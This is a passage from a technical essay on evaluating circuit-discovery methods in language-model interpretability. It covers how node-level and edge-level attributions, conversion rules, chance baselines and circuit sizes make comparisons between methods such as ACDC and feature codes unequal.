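Node attribution also did worse than edge attribution on most ordinary language models. The measure was the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, node attribution scored 0.38 with a single gradient and 0.27 with integrated gradients, while the corresponding edge methods scored 0.03. On easy science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, node attribution scored 0.69 and 0.67, only slightly better than random selection at 0.74, while the best edge methods scored 0.11.

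Mueller and colleagues suggest that node-level circuits do poorly because including a node means including many edges, so these circuits cannot be as sparse. This is a reasonable explanation for measures that compare circuits of the same size, but it does not apply to AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. They also selected individual neurons, each of which added little to the circuit's size. The more likely problem is that selecting a neuron includes all its outgoing connections, even those that don't matter. The edge methods could select among a component's destinations, but had to include its whole output.

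Node attribution did better on the other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, node attribution with integrated gradients scored 1.87, higher than any edge method. It also had the highest score on these questions in Gemma-2 2B. But a circuit can score higher on this measure by favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does. On the same Llama task, node attribution's average distance from full faithfulness was 0.33, compared with 0.14 for a leading edge method, so its circuits matched the model's behaviour less closely than that method's did.

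### Restoring unselected edges during a test

Researchers can also apply the any-member rule when they test a circuit, as in the Pythia study. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation, as opposed to edge-level evaluation, which leaves only the selected edges, $C$, intact. Source-level evaluation finds every node with at least one selected outgoing edge,

$$V_C = \{u : (u,v) \in C \text{ for some } v\},$$

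and then leaves all outgoing edges of these nodes intact.

The difference can be large. The graph of Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 edges and 409 possible sources, an average of about 197 outgoing edges per source. Selecting a single edge can therefore keep nearly 200 edges intact during the test.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of turning edges into nodes on a shared core, the edges that ACDC selected under all five of their conditions (four ranges of word frequency and a mixed control). Accuracy on the copying task ranged across models from 0.12 to 0.62 with only these edges intact, and from 0.51 to 0.99 with all outgoing edges of the same source nodes intact. The gap was smallest in the 70-million-parameter model (0.22) and largest in Pythia-1.4B (0.85), where accuracy rose from 0.12 to about 0.97.

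The edge-level result shows that the shared core lacks important connections, although the source-level result for Pythia-1.4B could suggest that the core is almost sufficient for the task. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges that ACDC had selected in at least three of the five conditions, they closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuits in all models except the smallest. The source-level test had restored connections like these automatically.

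MIB's weighted edge count also treats a node as all its outgoing edges, but it includes them in the circuit's size. Source-level evaluation is misleading when a researcher reports its accuracy alongside the much smaller number of edges the method selected.

The docstring results may contain a similar mismatch. The 464-edge circuit matches the full model's output more closely than the 37-edge reference does (KL divergence of 0.83 versus 1.1). If the 464 edges are all those leaving the eight heads and the input, which seems likely from their number, part of this advantage comes from connections to heads outside the circuit.

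### Faithfulness, precision and recall can move in different directions

The increase in accuracy in Pythia is an increase in faithfulness. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not measure the precision or recall of the selected edges because they had no reference circuit for the copying task.

The ten-head example shows that one measure can improve while another worsens. The five true edges 1→2, 3→4, 5→6, 7→8 and 9→10 start at heads 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Within the reference circuit, these heads have 25 outgoing connections, of which seven are true edges. Keeping all 25 instead of only the original five raises edge recall from 42% to 58% but lowers precision from 100% to 28%. Faithfulness would probably rise too, because more of the model's normal computation remains intact.

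The five wrong edges start at heads 1 to 5, which have 35 outgoing edges within the circuit. Seven of these are true edges, so including all 35 raises edge recall from 0 to 58% and precision from 0 to 20%. The restored edges could make this circuit look faithful even though the method selected no correct edges.

Scoring the same lists by their nodes instead raises precision and recall to 100% for both lists but leaves faithfulness unchanged, because researchers still test the same circuit. If a paper reports the precision of five selected edges and the faithfulness of the 25 edges left intact, the two scores therefore describe different circuits.

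## Why are comparisons across resolutions often not like-for-like?

Precision depends partly on the share of candidates that are correct, which changes with resolution. In GPT-2 small, 26 of the 144 attention heads belong to the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues described, so a random selection of heads has an expected precision of 18%, however many heads it contains. The expected precision of a random selection of layers is much higher.

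### Chance precision from token positions to layers

The published circuit has 26 heads, and layers 0 to 11 contain 2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 2, 4, 6 and 3 of them, respectively. If a layer counts as correct when it contains at least one of these heads, 11 of the 12 layers are correct. Selecting every layer then gives a precision of 92% and a recall of 100% without any information about the model. Covering 11 layers is not unusual either, because 26 heads drawn at random from GPT-2 small would also fall in 11 layers on average.

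The precision expected by chance is lower at finer resolutions. Wang and colleagues say their circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. A method that found exactly the right 26 heads but kept each one at every position would have 100% precision on heads but about 6% on pairs.

Converting a fine selection can also raise chance recall. Picking 1% of the heads at random finds 1% of the reference heads on average, while picking 1% of the heads' neurons at random finds 47% of them under the any-member rule, which selects a head if any of its neurons is selected. Expected precision is 18% in both cases. The baseline for F1 also varies, since selecting everything scores 0.12 for the Greater-Than heads, 0.31 for the IOI heads and 0.96 for the IOI layers.

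### Why AUROC hides the change

Because AUROC compares correct items with incorrect ones in pairs, it does not depend on how many there are of each, and random scores average 0.5 at every resolution. Precision does depend on these numbers. If $\pi$ is the share of candidates in the reference circuit, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

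Suppose a method finds 80% of the reference and wrongly selects 20% of everything else. Joining this point to the corners of the ROC plot with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.80 whatever the value of $\pi$, but the precision varies widely:

| Unit | In the IOI reference | Chance precision | Precision at $r = 0.8$, $f = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head at one token position | 1.1% of pairs | 1.1% | 4% |
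| Edge | 1,041 of 32,923 | 3.2% | 12% |
| Attention head | 26 of 144 | 18% | 47% |
| Layer | 11 of 12 | 92% | – |

The last cell is empty because only layer 1 lies outside the circuit, so the false-positive rate can only be 0 or 1. A method's AUROC over layers therefore depends entirely on where it ranks that layer.

Dividing precision by its chance value doesn't make the resolutions comparable, because the highest possible ratio is 1.09 for layers, 5.5 for heads and 32 for edges.

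The AUROC of random scores also varies around its average of 0.5 by different amounts at different resolutions. Its standard deviation is about 0.31 for the IOI layers, 0.06 for the IOI heads and 0.10 for the nine Greater-Than heads. For the IOI edges it would be 0.009 if every edge had an independent score, but it is larger when edges inherit their scores from nodes. An AUROC of 0.6 is therefore weak evidence for a list of Greater-Than heads but could be strong evidence for a list of edges.

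Faithfulness has a chance level too. Suppose a random ordering has a faithfulness of 0 until it includes half of the model and 1 when it includes all of it. In MIB, the area under the faithfulness curve between those two sizes is then $0.5 \times (0+1)/2 = 0.25$, which matches the random score Arora and colleagues report. The average distance from full faithfulness would be 0.75, and Mueller and colleagues measured 0.68 to 0.75 for random edges.

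*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* includes random circuits in its table of distances but not in its table of areas. In the table of areas, single-gradient node attribution scores 0.26 on both sets of science questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Without a row for random circuits, a reader could mistake this score for a weak result when it is at about chance level.

### Unequal sizes and settings

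A short list of components can have perfect precision because the method stopped early. In one ACDC run on IOI, Conmy and colleagues found nine heads, all in the reference, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 35%. This is still strong evidence that the method works, since nine heads drawn at random would all be in the reference about once in 18 million draws. With a much lower threshold, ACDC also found the negative name movers and previous token heads, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included several heads outside the reference.

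O'Neill and Bui say a key advantage of their feature codes over ACDC is that they find both negative name movers and one previous token head. ACDC finds these only at a very low threshold, which also adds many extra heads. But O'Neill and Bui's own list is also long, at 40 heads. A random list of 40 heads would include both negative name movers 7.6% of the time, compared with 0.35% for a random list of nine. A fair comparison would require lowering ACDC's threshold until it also returned 40 heads.

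Circuit sizes are easy to misread even when a paper reports them. The main results table in O'Neill and Bui lists results for both IOI and Greater-Than but gives only one head count per circuit, 26 for the reference and 40 for theirs. Their appendix shows that the Greater-Than circuits have 9 and 29 heads.

Percentages can also mislead. Arora and colleagues define a circuit's size as a share of the units being ranked, whereas MIB's weighted count measures it in edges. With heads, MLPs and the input as units, GPT-2 small has 157 nodes, so 1% is a single node and circuits at the three smallest test sizes (0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%) are empty. In the edge graph of Conmy and colleagues, 0.1% is 32 edges.

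A method's settings can affect a comparison as much as circuit size does. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with both KL divergence and logit difference, and recommend KL divergence. O'Neill and Bui average the two sets of results in their main figure, but their detailed table includes only those for logit difference, which they consider closer to their own method.

Including the omitted results would change the ranking. With KL divergence, ACDC has a higher node-level AUROC than both the fixed and the tuned feature codes on all three tasks. At the "edge level", it also scores higher than both on docstring and IOI, while the feature codes score higher on Greater-Than.

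Even how the ROC curve is drawn can favour one method. With the pessimistic curves used by Conmy and colleagues, a method that returns a single circuit with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate gets an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.80 if straight lines connect the points. ACDC produces one circuit per run, so its curve has gaps between thresholds, whereas feature codes score every head in one run, so their curve can have many more points.

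### Different candidates and uneven conversions

Two methods can also choose from different sets of components. The IOI list contains only heads. In early tests, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they removed any one MLP other than the first, but failed when they removed all the later MLPs together. A method that selects a later MLP may therefore be right about the model, even though that MLP would be scored as a mistake against the list of 26 heads.

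Adding the 12 MLPs to the candidates raises or lowers chance precision, depending on whether they count as correct. If none do, chance precision is 26/156, or 17%. If all 12 do, it is 38/156, or 24%.

The "node-level" scores in O'Neill and Bui's table are not like-for-like because the methods had to classify different items. The candidates for their own method are 144 whole heads, while the baseline scores come from Conmy and colleagues, whose nodes include MLPs and separate queries, keys and values.

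When Conmy and colleagues score by edges, the comparison is uneven because SP's and HISP's nodes have to be converted into edges, while ACDC needs no conversion. When they score by nodes, only ACDC needs converting. They report both versions, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

A rule may also have an advantage because researchers chose it after seeing the reference circuit. O'Neill and Bui chose the size of their circuits by maximising F1 against the reference. They also compared normalising head scores across all heads with normalising them within each layer, and adopted the method with the higher AUROC. Normalising within layers was clearly worse on IOI and docstring. But the HISP baseline keeps the layer normalisation from its original publication, and neither paper tests whether HISP would also improve without it.

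If a researcher tried 100 independent rankings that contain no information and reported the best, its AUROC would average about 0.66 for the IOI heads and 0.75 for the nine Greater-Than heads. O'Neill and Bui trained 100 autoencoders with different settings, but the resulting rankings contain real information and probably resemble each other, so the gain from choosing among them should be much smaller. Tuning raised AUROC by only 0.001 on IOI nodes, but by 0.107 on "edge-level" Greater-Than.

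One remedy is to choose the rule on one task and test it on another. O'Neill and Bui found that nearly the same cut-off maximised F1 on IOI and Greater-Than, so this might work for their method.

### Are methods comparable if they all end in a yes or no for each head?

O'Neill and Bui accept that their method and ACDC measure importance in fundamentally different ways, but they argue that the two can still be compared because both end with a yes or no for each head. They also point out that most of the published circuits consist of heads, so a list of heads is the natural thing to compare.

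This argument holds when the only question is which procedure produces the more accurate list of heads. One can score a method based on ablations and a method based on feature codes on the same 144 heads, regardless of how each works internally.

Their "edge-level" comparison, however, does not meet this condition, because it compares judgments about heads with scores for how well ACDC classified edges, including connections to MLPs. One could convert ACDC's edges into a list of heads, but the scores in the table are not based on such a list.

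Even if both methods produced a proper list of heads, the argument would be incomplete. In the running example, the signed sum, absolute sum and mean absolute score each convert the same 36 fine scores into a yes or no for each coarse node, with AUROCs of 0.83, 0.67 and 1. If three papers had each used a different one of these rules, a benchmark would appear to show that one attribution method was better than the others, although all three papers used the same method. A common output format makes it possible to compare complete procedures, but not to tell whether the fine scores or the conversion caused the difference.

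The common format also hides what each conversion discarded. O'Neill and Bui average over token positions, and by default they draw edges in their IOI circuit from every selected head in one layer to every selected head in the next. ACDC tests individual connections, but reducing its result to a list of heads discards what it found about them. The two lists could then get the same score even though one method found much more about the circuit.

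Comparing final lists is fair for someone who only needs to know which heads to study. It is not enough to show that one method is better at finding circuits, or that neurons or learned features are better units than whole heads.

### What a fair comparison needs

Six conditions would remove most of these differences. The table shows how far three of the published evaluations meet them:

| Condition | Conmy and colleagues | O'Neill and Bui | Mueller and colleagues |
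|---|---|---|---|
| One stated resolution for all methods | Yes, once for edges and once for nodes | No, heads against edges in half of the comparisons | Yes, edges |
| Direct scoring of coarse nodes | Yes, with SP and HISP | Partly, with differences in head activations | No, node methods scored neurons |
| Equal circuit sizes | Partly, by plotting results against edge count | Only for faithfulness | Yes |
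| Shuffled fine scores, with group sizes kept | No, but a test with shuffled weights | No, random heads | No, random edges |
| Several aggregation rules | No | Partly, different normalisations | No |
| Ablation test of the converted circuit | Yes, on the induction task | Yes | Yes |

Comparing methods at one resolution requires fixing the list of candidates as well as the type of unit. A paper that compares methods on IOI heads should state whether MLPs are candidates and how it labels them. If it also reports edges, it needs a score from every method for every edge, and it should state how it converts node scores to edge scores for methods that originally scored nodes.

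Scoring heads directly shows whether the finer resolution helped. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so patching each one to measure its exact effect takes 144 runs per prompt pair. If a list built from neuron scores is no better than one from whole-head patching, the extra detail did not help identify heads, although it may still help explain what they do. With attribution patching, direct scoring also checks the software, because the signed sum of the neuron scores should equal the head's direct score. A difference points to a mistake or lost signs.

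When comparing methods with a known circuit, a natural choice is to have each method return as many heads as that circuit contains. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so if every method returns 26, each method's precision equals its recall, and one can compare methods by counting correct heads. A random list of 26 heads contains 4.7 correct ones on average and rarely more than eight. For methods that return edges, one can add edges in order of importance until they involve 26 heads.

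MIB fixes the sizes in advance, but large circuits dominate its averages. Arora and colleagues point out that MIB tests sizes spaced roughly logarithmically but averages over size on a linear scale. Circuits containing 20% to 100% of the model account for 80% of the range, while circuits of up to 1% account for only 1%. Two methods can therefore have similar averages even if only one finds good small circuits. Arora and colleagues add a measure that uses a logarithmic scale for size and records how often the circuit prefers the right answer.

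Random heads or edges are an inadequate baseline for converted neuron scores because they don't reproduce the conversion's own biases. A better baseline is to shuffle the fine scores among the coarse nodes, keeping the number of units in each node, and then apply the same aggregation rule. In the running example, two of the five nodes are correct, so a random pair has an expected precision of 40%. Shuffling the 36 scores and ranking nodes by absolute sum almost always puts the MLP in the top two, because it has 20 units. The other place goes to a random head, so expected precision is only about 25%. The absolute sum's actual precision of 50% is twice that baseline, but only slightly above the 40% for random pairs.

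Shuffling within each type of component, so that heads exchange scores only with other heads, would also preserve typical differences between head and MLP scores. None of the three evaluations in the table uses either version, so this baseline is a proposal based on the size biases of the aggregation rules, not an established practice.

In a related control, Conmy and colleagues ran the discovery methods on a model with shuffled weights, which should not contain the circuit. They found that HISP and SP with zero ablation, and to some extent SP with contrasting activations, could still improve the metric on this model. They take this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist. However, this control cannot isolate the effect of aggregation, because shuffling the weights also changes the fine scores.

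Random baseline circuits should also be drawn from all heads, including those in the circuit being tested. O'Neill and Bui compare their 40-head IOI circuit with "random complement" circuits of the same size. If, as the name suggests, they drew these only from heads outside their circuit, the baseline is too weak. A random 40 of all 144 heads would include about seven reference heads on average, but 40 drawn from the leftover heads would include fewer, because the method has already selected many of them. For their faithfulness curves, they draw random heads without this apparent restriction.

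Reporting results under several conversion rules would show whether they depend on the choice of rule. The BlackboxNLP shared task is a useful precedent because it separates scoring components from selecting a circuit. One team, Nikankin and colleagues, worked mainly on selection. They started from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, removed edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, fixed the share of edges with positive scores, and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation procedure.

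With the new selection, the average distance from full faithfulness on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.45, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for the two standard versions of the scoring method. The area under the curve, where higher is better, was 1.22, compared with 0.79 and 1.05. The new selection therefore worsened the first measure and improved the second. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it hardly changed either measure. These submissions work with edges throughout, so they do not test rules for turning neurons into heads, but they show that the selection step alone can change a benchmark result considerably.

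Finally, the ablation test has to use the converted circuit. If a neuron-level method yields 40 heads, the test should keep those 40 heads whole and replace the rest. O'Neill and Bui do this, but they replace only attention heads, so the MLPs stay active even in the smallest circuits.

The details of an ablation test can change the result even for the reference circuit. The 26 IOI heads reach 116% of the full model's logit difference in O'Neill and Bui's test, but the reference edges reach only 79% in Conmy and colleagues' test. The two papers also use different contrasting prompts, and Conmy and colleagues use only one of the original templates. Ablation results from separate papers are therefore comparable only if the prompts, replacement activations and treatment of MLPs also match.
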